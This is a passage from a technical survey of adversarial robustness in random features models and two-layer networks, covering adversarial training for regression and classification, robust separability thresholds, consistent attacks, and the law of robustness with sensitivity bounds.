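Training against perturbations of the features instead of the inputs, as *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proposes, would have a similar effect. In a random features model, a worst-case feature perturbation of length ε adds ε‖θ‖ to each residual, whereas an input perturbation adds εs. A wide model trained on feature perturbations should therefore approach the minimum-norm interpolator as it fits the data, and keep most of the signal. In the paper's comparison, this training adapted to the target about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty, and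 it needed no tuning. The test data were clean, so the comparison does not show how the method performs under attack.

Early stopping is another plausible remedy. When gradient descent starts from zero, it fits the linear component first. With three examples per dimension and a weak attack, the residuals that the linear component can explain shrink about nine times as fast, on average, as the rest. Memorization comes later, and the gradient penalty then gradually removes the linear component. Stopping before that point should preserve much of the signal. Donhauser and colleagues report results that make this more credible, but they did not test random features models.

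These calculations all concern very wide models. Mei and Montanari found that standard risk falls steadily as N grows if the best ridge penalty is used. Showing the same for adversarial risk would require solving the penalized problem at every width, including near N = n, where the large-N approximations do not hold.

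## What is known for classification

Most work on adversarial examples is about classification, where the label y is either 1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of f(x). The robust classification error is the probability that an adversary can make this prediction wrong:

P(y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary classification error, called the clean error below. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

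### How an attack reduces the margin

The margin, y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is correct, so the adversary has to push it down to zero. For a linear score θ·x, the worst perturbation of length ε is δ = −yεθ/‖θ‖, which lowers the margin by ε‖θ‖. Other limits on the perturbation replace ‖θ‖ with a different norm. For example, if the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

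Hassani and Javanmard prove that a random features model is nearly linear around a data point. Their proof does not involve the labels, so it also applies to classification. The strongest attack of size ε therefore lowers the margin by about εs, where s is the gradient norm, and the robust error is approximately P(y·f(x) ≤ εs). This is an inference from their regression paper. Proving it for trained classifiers would also require showing that classification training produces weights that meet their conditions.

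Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes f and s by the same factor and leaves every predicted sign unchanged, so only the margin relative to the gradient norm matters. In regression, a model can limit the damage from an attack by shrinking towards the zero predictor. Shrinking does not help a classifier, which needs more signal in its output per unit of gradient.

Suppose that the true label is the sign of β·x. By Gaussian equivalence, the output of a random features model behaves like a·(β·x) + vG, where a is the slope along β, G is independent Gaussian noise and v is the size of that noise. The robust error is then

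P(a|Z| + vG ≤ εs), with Z standard Gaussian.

Two random features classifiers can have the same clean error but different robust errors, because the clean error depends only on v/a, while the robust error also depends on where the noise comes from. When a = v = 1, for example, the clean error is 25%. If all the noise comes from a linear component pointing in a wrong direction, s is 1.41 and the robust error at ε = 0.5 is 48%. If it all comes from the nonlinear component of ReLU features, s is 1.94 and the robust error is 57%.

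### Linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures

The exact results for adversarially trained classifiers are mostly about linear models. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians. An input with label y is yμ plus standard Gaussian noise, so the two classes have centers μ and −μ. The length of μ stays fixed as n and d grow in proportion. For a linear classifier with weights θ facing a Euclidean adversary, the robust accuracy is

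Φ(μ·θ/‖θ‖ − ε),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The attack subtracts the same ε for every θ, so whichever classifier is most accurate on clean inputs is also the most robust. A linear model of this kind therefore cannot show extra parameters helping clean accuracy while hurting robustness.

Training behaves differently depending on whether the data are robustly separable, meaning that some θ satisfies y_i θ·x_i > ε‖θ‖ for every training example. Geometrically, every training point is then on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than ε away from it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that there is a sharp threshold. After a change of variables, their formula for a Euclidean adversary is

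n/d = max over u of (1 − u²)/E[(max(ε − u‖μ‖ + G, 0))²],

where u is the cosine of the angle between θ and μ, and G is standard Gaussian. Below this value of n/d, the data are robustly separable with probability tending to 1, and above it they are not. (The paper's general formula prints a minimum where its worked examples use a maximum.)

With ‖μ‖ = 1, the threshold is about 3.7 examples per dimension without an attack, 1.5 at ε = 0.5 and 0.72 at ε = 1. A linear classifier therefore needs more than 0.27, 0.66 and 1.39 parameters per example (d/n), respectively. Fitting the training data robustly at ε = 1 takes about five times as many parameters as fitting them without an attack.

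When the data are robustly separable, scaling up the weights drives losses such as the logistic loss to zero, so the weights grow without limit during training. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that under gradient descent their direction converges to that of the θ that minimizes ‖θ‖² subject to y_i θ·x_i − ε‖θ‖ ≥ 1 for all i. With a Euclidean adversary, this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training point as far from the boundary as possible. The attack reduces every point's distance to the boundary by the same ε, so adversarial training selects the same direction and has no effect on clean accuracy.

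When the data are not robustly separable, Euclidean adversarial training improves clean accuracy and, by the formula above, robust accuracy against any fixed attack. With attacks on each coordinate, clean and robust accuracy can diverge because the sum of the absolute weights is not a fixed multiple of ‖θ‖. Training against these attacks reduces clean accuracy in the separable regime. Past the threshold, clean accuracy first improves as ε increases, then falls. In simulations with d = 400, averages over 100 trials closely match the theory.

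### More parameters in a linear classifier

For both kinds of attack, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy falls steadily as d/n grows, without double descent. With a Euclidean adversary, robust accuracy must fall too.

Their appendix gives a closed formula for a simpler classifier whose weights are the average of y_i x_i over the training set. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and a Euclidean adversary, its accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + d/n)) on clean inputs and Φ(1/√(1 + d/n) − ε) under attack:

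| d/n | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% |
| 10 | 62% | 42% |

This averaging classifier is slightly more robust against Euclidean attacks than the adversarially trained one. Both get worse as d grows because the distance between the class centers is fixed, and extra coordinates add noise without making the classes easier to tell apart. As in linear regression, changing the number of parameters also changes the data.

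*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives exact errors for both Gaussian mixtures and generalized linear models, in which the label depends on β·x, possibly with noise. The generalized linear models are closer to Hassani and Javanmard's regression problem. The analysis includes a ridge penalty and allows correlated inputs. As in regression, a few scalar unknowns determine the limiting errors.

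Taheri and colleagues plot the clean and robust errors for Gaussian mixtures, using the hinge loss (max(1 − margin, 0)) and attacks on each coordinate. Both errors fall as the ratio of examples to parameters (n/d) grows, with a second sharp drop just after the data stop being robustly separable. More parameters per example therefore again means more errors of both kinds. Taheri and colleagues contrast this with adversarially trained linear regression, where double descent does appear. The difference probably arises partly because regression weights become very large near the interpolation threshold, whereas a classifier's predictions do not depend on the length of its weight vector. However, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cite earlier work that found double descent in ordinary classification when the learner sees only some of the relevant coordinates.

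The best training radius is usually larger than the attack radius at test time, and it increases as data become scarcer. But for the Gaussian mixture with unlimited data and a Euclidean adversary, Taheri and colleagues prove that any training radius between 0 and 1 gives the lowest possible robust error against attacks in the same range. So the harm from a large d/n again comes from estimating with limited data.

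### Extending the results to random features

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi sketch how their analysis might extend to classifiers of the form sign(θ·σ(Wx)). They suggest replacing the nonlinear features with the noisy linear model, showing that the replacement is valid under attack, and applying the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. They call this a promising direction but do not carry it out. A later version of their paper notes that Hassani and Javanmard took a similar approach for regression.

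As in the regression proof, the first step has to be simplifying the attack, because replacing the features first would omit the nonlinear part of the gradient. For a classifier with loss ℓ, this step gives

(1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i θ·r_i − ε‖Jθ‖),

where r_i is the feature vector of example i and ‖Jθ‖ = s. Gaussian features can then replace the r_i. Taheri and colleagues had described random features as difficult because the inner maximization has no closed form, and proposed a linear approximation. Hassani and Javanmard's later bounds justify that approximation for weights that meet their conditions.

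The resulting Gaussian problem looks solvable. Setting t = Jθ turns it into training a linear classifier t on correlated Gaussian inputs against a Euclidean adversary, because the gradient norm becomes ‖t‖. Montanari and colleagues show that, given the Gaussian features, the labels follow a generalized linear model. Taheri and colleagues study this kind of problem, but their formula may not apply directly because it averages over the eigenvalues of the input covariance without accounting for which eigenvectors carry the signal. When there are more features than input dimensions, the signal is confined to d of the N eigenvectors.

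Proving that real random features give the same answer is harder. The regression proof handles a squared loss with a small penalty that keeps the weights bounded. Without a penalty, a classifier's weights diverge whenever the data are robustly separable, so a proof would have to analyze the direction of the weights instead.

### Universality of maximum-margin classifiers

Montanari and colleagues solve this problem for training without an adversary. They consider the maximum-margin classifier, which maximizes the smallest value of y_i θ·r_i over weight vectors θ of length 1. The inputs x are Gaussian, and each label is a noisy function of β·x. They prove that nonlinear and Gaussian features give the same limiting margin, the same clean error, and the same threshold for N/n above which the training data become linearly separable.

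Earlier proofs of Gaussian equivalence covered losses that average over the training examples, so no single example has much influence. But the margin is a minimum over examples, so one bad example could determine it. The proof addresses this by writing the classifier as a weighted combination of its support vectors, which are the training examples at the minimum margin. The number of support vectors is proportional to n, so many examples share the influence.

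The theorem covers classifiers with nonlinear random features, but only on clean inputs. Its margin is a distance in feature space, whereas the adversary moves the input. Converting the margin into a distance in input space requires the gradient norm s, and with ‖θ‖ fixed at 1, finding s requires the limit of ‖Wᵀθ‖. The clean error does not determine this limit, as the example with 48% and 57% robust error shows. Extending the theorem to adversarial inputs would therefore require a separate proof that ‖Wᵀθ‖ has the same limit for both kinds of features. The theorem also excludes ReLU.

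Even with these gaps filled, the result would apply only to the robustness of ordinary maximum-margin training. Adversarial training would need a separate proof because its constraint, y_i θ·r_i − εs ≥ 1, contains the gradient norm.

### Attacks that preserve the true label

Some successful attacks change the true label as well as the prediction. If x is close to the true boundary, an attack can move it across. Even a perfect classifier would then change its answer, and the robust error would count this as a failure. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate such cases from genuine failures of the model. They call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but leaves the true score, such as β·x, unchanged. Donhauser and colleagues used the same restriction in their regression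 example.

They define two new errors:

- The consistent robust error is the probability that the model is wrong at x or that some perturbation with the same true score makes it wrong.
- The consistent boundary error counts only the points that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

The consistent robust error is therefore the sum of the clean error and the consistent boundary error.

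For a linear classifier, a Euclidean consistent attack can use only the part of θ orthogonal to β, so it lowers the margin by ε‖θ⊥‖ instead of ε‖θ‖. If the cosine between θ and β is 0.9 and the labels have no noise, a consistent attack of radius ε lowers the margin as much as an unrestricted attack of radius 0.44ε. Consistent attacks have no effect only when θ points exactly along β. Vilucchio and colleagues note that under their assumptions even the best possible estimator doesn't achieve this alignment at finite n/d.

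To study overparameterization, they use a model in which d hidden variables determine the label, and the N observed features are a linear function of those variables plus noise. For N ≥ d, the first d features each contain one hidden variable and the rest are pure noise. Each feature's noise has variance 1/N, so adding features also reduces the noise in the informative ones. They derive exact limits for linear classifiers adversarially trained on these features.

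With the best training radius and ridge penalty, all three errors fall as n/d grows. Over the plotted range of N/n, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stay nearly constant or rise slightly as N/n grows, while the consistent robust error falls. Since the consistent robust error includes the clean error, extra features must be removing ordinary mistakes faster than they make correctly classified points vulnerable. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same data shows similar trends, but its hidden layer is fixed at 256 units, and the experiment varies the number of inputs instead.

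Both trends reverse in their result for N/n going to infinity, where the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. In this expansion, the correlation between the model's output and the true score goes to zero, so the clean error approaches 50%. The boundary error falls because the model classifies fewer points correctly before any attack.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the model. With ordinary training and a strong ridge penalty, the weights become proportional to the average of y_i times the feature vector. For n/d = 3 and noiseless labels, a calculation shows that this classifier's clean error is about 20% as N grows, far below 50%. The expansion therefore cannot describe training with a penalty tuned for clean accuracy.

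This model also differs from real random features because its training perturbs the observed features, while its test-time attack moves the hidden variables and leaves the noise unchanged. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that a model can reduce its vulnerability by putting most of its weight on directions that contain only noise. In a ReLU random features model, the corresponding weights satisfy Wᵀθ = 0 and still have a gradient norm of ‖θ‖/2, so relying on them would not protect the model. The exact limits are proved for the model with hidden variables, and Gaussian equivalence for ordinary training does not extend those proofs to attacks on random features. Vilucchio and colleagues describe the effect of overparameterization on robust classification as an open question before presenting their results.

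### Do very wide classifiers lose the signal?

In regression, adversarial training makes a very wide random features model lose the signal. The formulas for s and Gaussian equivalence suggest that classification can differ. The following calculation is an inference from them, not a published theorem.

A wide enough model can fit labels of 1 and −1 exactly using only its nonlinear component. The worst-case margin is still positive at every training point if ε times the gradient norm of this fit is below 1. For ReLU features, this gives a sufficient condition for robust separability:

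N > d + n(1 + 2.75ε²).

With n/d = 3 and ε = 1, the condition holds once N/n exceeds about 4.1. Extra features therefore let the model fit the training data robustly, even against strong attacks.

In regression, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest gradient norm. In classification, losses such as the logistic loss approach zero as the parameters grow along any direction that robustly separates the data. If gradient descent behaves as it does for linear classifiers, it minimizes ‖θ‖² subject to y_i θ·r_i − εs ≥ 1. The squared norms needed to represent the signal and to memorize labels are both proportional to 1/N, so widening the model does not favor memorization.

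Working through this problem at infinite width, for noiseless labels given by the sign of β·x, shows that the trained model keeps a linear component as long as

ε < √(2/π + d/n).

The limit is about 0.98 for three examples per dimension.

Extra features could still hurt robust classification in other ways. Donhauser and colleagues found robust overfitting in adversarially trained logistic regression. The nonlinear component of random features also adds more to the gradient than to the output. And although some of the signal remains at infinite width, a narrower model may be more robust. Checking this would require solving the classification problem at every N/n, as Hassani and Javanmard did for regression.

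## Smooth interpolation and the law of robustness

Hassani and Javanmard's curves show that extra features can raise adversarial risk. Other theorems show that a model that fits noisy labels can have small gradients everywhere only if it has many parameters, often far more than one per training example. The two sets of results are compatible, although they seem to conflict. They bound different quantities and measure gradients on different scales.

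### One neuron per example

The theorems measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. For a differentiable function, this is the largest gradient norm over all inputs. The gradient norm s is an average over typical inputs, so it cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, asked how large a fully trained two-layer network must be to fit data smoothly. Their inputs have length 1, or almost exactly 1, and point in random directions. The labels are random signs, so there is nothing to learn, and any fit is pure memorization. They conjectured that, with high probability, every network with m neurons that fits n such examples has

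Lip(f) ≥ c√(n/m),

where c is a constant.

Memorizing the labels takes only about n/d neurons. At that size, the conjecture implies a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as d grows would take about n neurons, or d times as many.

It is easy to construct a smooth fit with n neurons. Random unit vectors in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so a single neuron can respond to one training input x_i and ignore the others:

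10·y_i·ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9).

This function equals y_i at x_i and zero wherever x_i·x is below 0.9, which includes all the other training inputs. The sum of n such neurons fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 10.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as n proportional to d. They also trained networks on random data of increasing dimension. The largest gradient they found stayed roughly constant for networks with m = n, but grew roughly in proportion to √d for networks with m = 10n/d.

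### The general bound

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar bound for almost any model with p trained parameters, including deep networks. The inputs again have length about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance τ². If the average squared training error is at most τ² − η, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ (η/τ)·√(nd/p),

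up to constants and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, which gives the conjectured √(n/m). A random features model trains only its N second-layer weights, so its bound is √(nd/N), and a constant Lipschitz constant requires about nd features.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. In this setting, isoperimetry means that every function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its mean:

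P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Gaussian inputs and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere have this property. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow for an exact fit to labels of 1 and −1:

1. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f equals that label at a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/(2cL²)).
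2. About half of the n examples have that label. They are independent, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/(4cL²)).
3. Among M such functions, the probability that at least one fits the data is at most M times as large.
4. Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid turns the model into a finite set of functions, with log M of order p up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore unlikely unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

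For an approximate fit to noisy labels, the proof uses the fact that a function's training error can fall below the noise level only if the function correlates with the noise. Isoperimetry makes a large correlation just as unlikely for any fixed smooth function.

The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, because a sum of n smooth bumps, one centered on each training input, has an O(1) Lipschitz constant and needs only n(d + 1) parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also show that training a large network and then compressing it does not avoid the law, unless the original network is exponentially large.

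Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and call the comparison highly speculative. If the images have an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, nd is between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. The networks in those experiments became robust once they had between 2×10⁵ and 3×10⁶ parameters.

The theorem's constants are too weak to support such a comparison. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives the bound with an explicit factor of η/512. For η = 0.5 and c = 1, the bound exceeds 1 only if nd is more than about a million times p. The law therefore describes how the smallest possible Lipschitz constant changes with p, but it does not predict how many parameters a real network needs to become smooth.

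Much of the law's strength comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and, according to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary bounded inputs. With 60,000 examples and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so this bound barely restricts high-dimensional models.

### Networks with arbitrary weights

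The rounding argument fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because no finite grid covers them. Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on the weights is necessary for three-layer networks by constructing some with enormous weights that violate the law. The original conjecture for two-layer networks has no such limit, so their theorem did not settle it.

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, claims a proof for piecewise-linear activations, up to a logarithm. For ReLU, the bound is

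Lip(f) ≥ c·η·√(n/((m + 1)·log(C(m + 1)nd/η))),

where c and C are constants. The inputs are Gaussian or uniform on the unit sphere, as in the original conjecture.

The difficulty is that large weights do not always make a function steep. For example, two identical neurons with second-layer weights of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel completely. Shmalo therefore counts functions instead of weights, after rewriting each network in a standard form. A ReLU neuron has its kink on a hyperplane, and neurons that share a hyperplane can be merged. What remains is a linear function plus a constant and a sum of terms

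α_j·ReLU(u_j·x − t_j),

where each u_j has length 1 and no two terms share a hyperplane.

Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Some point on the hyperplane of term j lies on none of the other hyperplanes, because they cover only a negligible part of it. Near that point, every other term is linear, so crossing the hyperplane in the direction u_j changes the slope of f by exactly α_j. If f has Lipschitz constant L, its slope always lies between −L and L, so |α_j| is at most 2L.

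A smooth network therefore has bounded coefficients in the standard form, however large its original weights were. Rounding these coefficients gives a finite set of functions, and the rest of the proof is similar to Bubeck and Sellke's. On the unit sphere, the bound on α_j becomes 2L/√(1 − t_j²), and the argument requires d ≥ 3 because on a circle each kink consists of only two points, both of which may lie on other kinks.

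The argument about kinks is short and easy to check. The full theorem is less certain, since it comes from a single-author preprint of July 2026 that other mathematicians still need to verify. Even if it is correct, part of the conjecture stays open, because the logarithm remains and the method does not extend to smooth activations. It does not extend because the difference between two nearly identical smooth neurons can have a moderate slope even when their weights are huge, so a bound on the slope does not bound the weights.

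### Minimum-norm random features

The law limits how smooth a fitted model can possibly be, but training may find a much steeper one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study this question using the sensitivity of a model at an input x:

S(x) = ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖.

Rescaling the inputs does not change the sensitivity. If an adversary moves x by a small fraction of its length, the output changes by at most about that fraction times S(x). Bombari and colleagues call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows. For Gaussian inputs of length about √d, the sensitivity is about √d·s.

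Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, had earlier derived lower bounds on the root-mean-square gradient. He argues that the Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because a function may be steep only in a region that test inputs almost never reach. His inputs have length 1, and the number of random features is proportional to d. He considers models whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, which include the minimum-norm interpolator and ridge regression. If such a model fits the data below the noise level, its gradient norm is at least of order

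(τ² − training error)·√n,

up to logarithmic factors. The minimum-norm interpolator with ReLU features attains this order when n is also proportional to d.

When N is proportional to d, the general bound √(nd/N) is of order √n, the same order as Dohmatob's result for finite width. At infinite width, the general bound falls to zero, but Dohmatob's lower bound is still of order √n when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Adding features thus makes a smooth fit possible, but the minimum-norm interpolator does not become smooth.

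Bombari and colleagues prove a similar result for a large but finite number of features. Their theorem gives the minimum-norm interpolator a sensitivity of at least order n^(1/6) at a new test input, with high probability and regardless of N. It makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs have length √d and mean zero, and they satisfy isoperimetry.
- The labels are a function of the input plus independent noise.
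- N is larger than both n and d by more than logarithmic factors.
- n is smaller than d^(3/2) by more than logarithmic factors.
- The activation is nonlinear and smooth, and its mean derivative E[σ′(G)] is not zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. The trained weights are a linear function of the labels, so the gradient at a test input x is A(x)y for some d × n matrix A(x). The label noise alone makes the sensitivity at least (τ/2)·√d·‖A(x)‖, where ‖A(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
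2. The matrix A(x) is approximately an interaction matrix times the inverse of the kernel matrix. The interaction matrix combines the features' gradients at x with the features of the training examples. The kernel matrix contains the inner products between the training examples' feature vectors. After centering the features, its largest eigenvalue is at most of order Nn/d when n ≥ d.
3. The interaction matrix has a norm of about E[σ′(G)]²·N√(n/d).

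Up to constants, the lower bound is therefore

√d · d/(Nn) · N√(n/d) = d/√n.

The number of features cancels, so extra width does not help. Since n is smaller than d^(3/2), d/√n is larger than n^(1/6). The exponent 1/6 comes from the least favorable case, where n is close to d^(3/2). When n is proportional to d, the same calculation gives a lower bound of order √n.

The mean derivative E[σ′(G)] equals μ1, the coefficient of the linear part of each feature. We can see why this part matters in the ReLU model, even though ReLU is not smooth enough for the theorem. The linear component of a very wide minimum-norm interpolator is nearly a ridge regression whose penalty does not depend on N, so it fits some of the label noise at any width. For n/d = 3 and τ² = 0.5, the noise alone gives the linear component a gradient of length 0.40 at infinite width, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 4 at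 d = 100 and 40 at d = 10,000. If μ1 is zero, only the nonlinear component can fit the noise, and its gradient shrinks as the number of features grows.

Bombari and colleagues compared random features with a tanh activation, which has a positive mean derivative, and with the activation z², whose mean derivative is zero. They used 400, 800 and 1,600 training examples and averaged over ten trials. On Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000, the tanh model's sensitivity leveled off as N grew, while the z² model's sensitivity was much lower and kept falling. The activation had a similar effect on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. The plots show sensitivity, not error under attack, so we cannot tell from them which model predicts better.

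### Neural tangent models

A neural tangent model is the linear approximation of a network whose weights barely move from their initial values during training. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to those weights, so a two-layer network with m neurons and a trained first layer has about md tangent features, compared with m random features.

For even activations, which satisfy σ(−z) = σ(z), Bombari and colleagues prove that a tangent model trained by gradient descent has a sensitivity of at most order

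(1 + √(n/m))·√(n/m),

up to a logarithm. The number of neurons can be at most proportional to d, and the network's output has to start at zero. When m is at least proportional to n, the bound becomes √(nd/p), the same order as the law's lower bound. In that range, gradient descent makes the model about as smooth as any model with p parameters can be.

However, the match holds only when m is at least proportional to n and at most proportional to d, which requires n to be at most proportional to d. With fewer neurons than examples, the upper bound is of order n/m, which is larger than the law's lower bound of order √(n/m).

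In experiments with the z² activation, the tangent model's sensitivity fell as the number of parameters grew. With tanh, it leveled off at about ten times the z² value on synthetic data, and the difference was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Based on these results, Bombari and colleagues conjecture that an even activation may be necessary for robustness.

An even activation also limits what a model can learn. Replacing x with −x leaves every random feature and every tangent feature unchanged, so the model makes the same prediction at both points and cannot represent any part of a linear target β·x. Despite the model's low sensitivity, its standard risk on the data in Hassani and Javanmard's analysis would be at least 1 + τ², the risk of always predicting zero.

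The initial weights can make a tangent model less robust. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, show that a tangent model whose output does not start at zero keeps an extra gradient from its random initial function. In their setting, this extra gradient does not change the average test error. They confirmed the effect in simulations with d = 450 and a million training examples.

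Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study deep ReLU networks in the tangent approximation, with d fixed and n growing. For a target with q derivatives (in the Sobolev sense), they prove that the best possible adversarial risk, measured against the noiseless target, is of order

ε^(2·min(1,q)) + n^(−2q/(2q+d)).

The first term is the attack damage that no estimator can avoid, and the second is the error from estimating the target from limited data. Ordinary training with early stopping reaches this rate. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the adversarial risk diverges.

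Hou and colleagues also study a spiky-kernel estimator that interpolates the labels and still converges to the target on clean inputs. Its adversarial risk becomes infinite after a finite training time. As in Peng and Yang's work, the adversary can move test inputs onto the spikes. Because the comparison varies training time, not the number of parameters, it supports early stopping more directly than it supports small models.

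### Smoothness without label noise

Dohmatob and Bietti also study models trained on unlimited data, which removes overfitting and leaves only the effect of what each model can represent. Their target is a noiseless quadratic function of Gaussian inputs, and the number of neurons is proportional to d. They divide the test error by the target's variance, and the model's mean squared gradient by the target's. For several kinds of two-layer models, these two ratios add up to 1.

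With a quadratic activation, this trade-off arises because least squares splits the target's variance into a part that the model learns and a part that it misses. The mean squared gradient of a quadratic function is always twice its variance, so a model that learns 70% of the variance has a relative test error of 0.3 and 70% of the target's mean squared gradient. These two fractions add up to 1, and the paper's formulas give the same sum for random features with other activations in the limit of a very wide model.

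Adding neurons makes random features models steeper because they learn more of the target. A model with a smaller gradient than the target has learned less of it, so its smoothness is not evidence that it predicts better under attack.

### The bounds on a common scale

The results use two conventions for input length, and sensitivity puts them on the same scale. Dividing sensitivity by √d gives the gradient norm s for inputs of length √d. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

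| Result | Model and training | Input norm | Attack size relative to the input | Quantity bounded | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues (conjecture) | Any fit with m neurons | 1 | Constant | Largest gradient | At least √(n/m) |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Any fit with p bounded parameters | About 1 | Constant | Largest gradient | At least √(nd/p) |
| Shmalo (preprint) | Any fit with m piecewise-linear neurons | About 1 | Constant | Largest gradient | At least √(n/m) |
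| Dohmatob | Minimum-norm or ridge, N proportional to d | 1 | Constant | Average gradient | At least √n |
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | Minimum-norm, N much larger than n and d | √d | Constant | Gradient at a test input | At least n^(1/6) |
| Bombari and colleagues, tangent model | Gradient descent, even activation, m at least n | √d | Constant | Gradient at a test input | At most √(nd/p) |
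| Dohmatob and Bietti | Random features, unlimited data | √d | About 1/√d | Average gradient | At most the target's, of order √d |
| Hassani and Javanmard's model | Adversarial training, large N/n | √d | ε/√d | Gradient norm s | About √(nd/N) |

Most of these papers bound gradients without specifying an attack, so for them the fourth column gives the attack size at which a constant sensitivity would keep the change in output bounded. The last row comes from solving the simplified training loss at large N/n, not from a published theorem.

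The difference in attack size explains why a model can count as non-robust by one standard and do well by the other. The true function β·x has a gradient of length 1, so its sensitivity is √d. It fails Bombari and colleagues' test for robustness because an attack proportional to the input's length could change its output by an amount proportional to √d. But an attack of constant length ε changes its output by at most ε. Similarly, the minimum-norm random features model with N/n = 30, n/d = 3 and τ² = 0.5 has a sensitivity of about 9.8 at d = 100, which grows with √d. Yet an attack with ε = 0.1 raises its risk only from 0.71 to 0.85.

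### Why a smooth interpolator can have a high adversarial risk

The law gives a necessary condition for smooth interpolation. It does not guarantee that a model with enough parameters will be smooth, or that a smooth model will predict well on new inputs. Adversarial risk depends on both the error M and the gradient norm s, while the law concerns only training error and the largest gradient.

For inputs of length √d, the law of robustness permits gradients of order √(n/N). When N/n is large and τ² = 0.5, an adversarially trained random features model has a gradient norm of about 2√(n/N), so its typical gradient falls at the rate the law permits. (The law applies to the largest gradient. Bubeck and Sellke note that some functions interpolate with an exponentially small average squared gradient.) But this model also loses the signal, so under a weak attack it has a higher adversarial risk than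 the steeper model from ordinary training.

On Gaussian inputs, this conflict between smoothness and prediction arises for any model. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function's output by its mean squared gradient, s². If the sensitivity stays constant as d grows, s is of order 1/√d, so the standard deviation of the output on new inputs is at most of order 1/√d. When d is large, the function is therefore almost constant on new inputs, even if it fits every training label.

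The construction with one neuron per example is an extreme case. Each neuron is active only where x_i·x is above 0.9, but a new random input typically has an inner product of about 1/√d with each training input. So the network outputs exactly zero on almost all new inputs. An adversary would have to move such an input by almost its full length to activate a neuron. The network has enough parameters, interpolates smoothly and is very hard to attack, but on new inputs it predicts no better than a model that ignores its input.

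When the inputs form well-separated clusters, a smooth function is nearly constant within each cluster but can take different values in different clusters. Such a function can be accurate if the label depends mainly on the cluster. The law covers such mixtures of clusters, provided there are not too many clusters for the number of examples. Extra parameters may then allow a model to fit the remaining label noise without becoming steep. Hassani and Javanmard's Gaussian inputs have no such clusters.

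The law also gives only a weak lower bound for models that fit little of the noise. With n/d = 100 and τ² = 0.5, a random features model at N/n = 0.1 has an average squared training error of about 0.485 after ordinary training. This is only 0.015 below the noise level, so the factor η makes the bound very small. Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 is close to its minimum near this model size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can avoid the need for a large model in the same way, by ending training once the error reaches the noise level.

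They describe the relation between the law and the robust error on new data as "a fantastic open problem". More and colleagues prove one link between them. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of radius ε raises each training residual by at most Lε. On new data, the error is at least the label noise τ². The gap between the adversarial risk and the worst-case training error is therefore at least

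τ² − (√(training error) + Lε)².

The guaranteed gap is larger for smoother functions because attacks raise their training error less. For the adversarially trained model at N/n = 30 and ε = 0.1, using s in place of L gives a gap of about 0.50. The actual gap is larger, about 1.46, because the bound includes only the label noise, while most of this model's error on new inputs comes from the signal it has lost.

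## Experiments with random feature classifiers and wide networks

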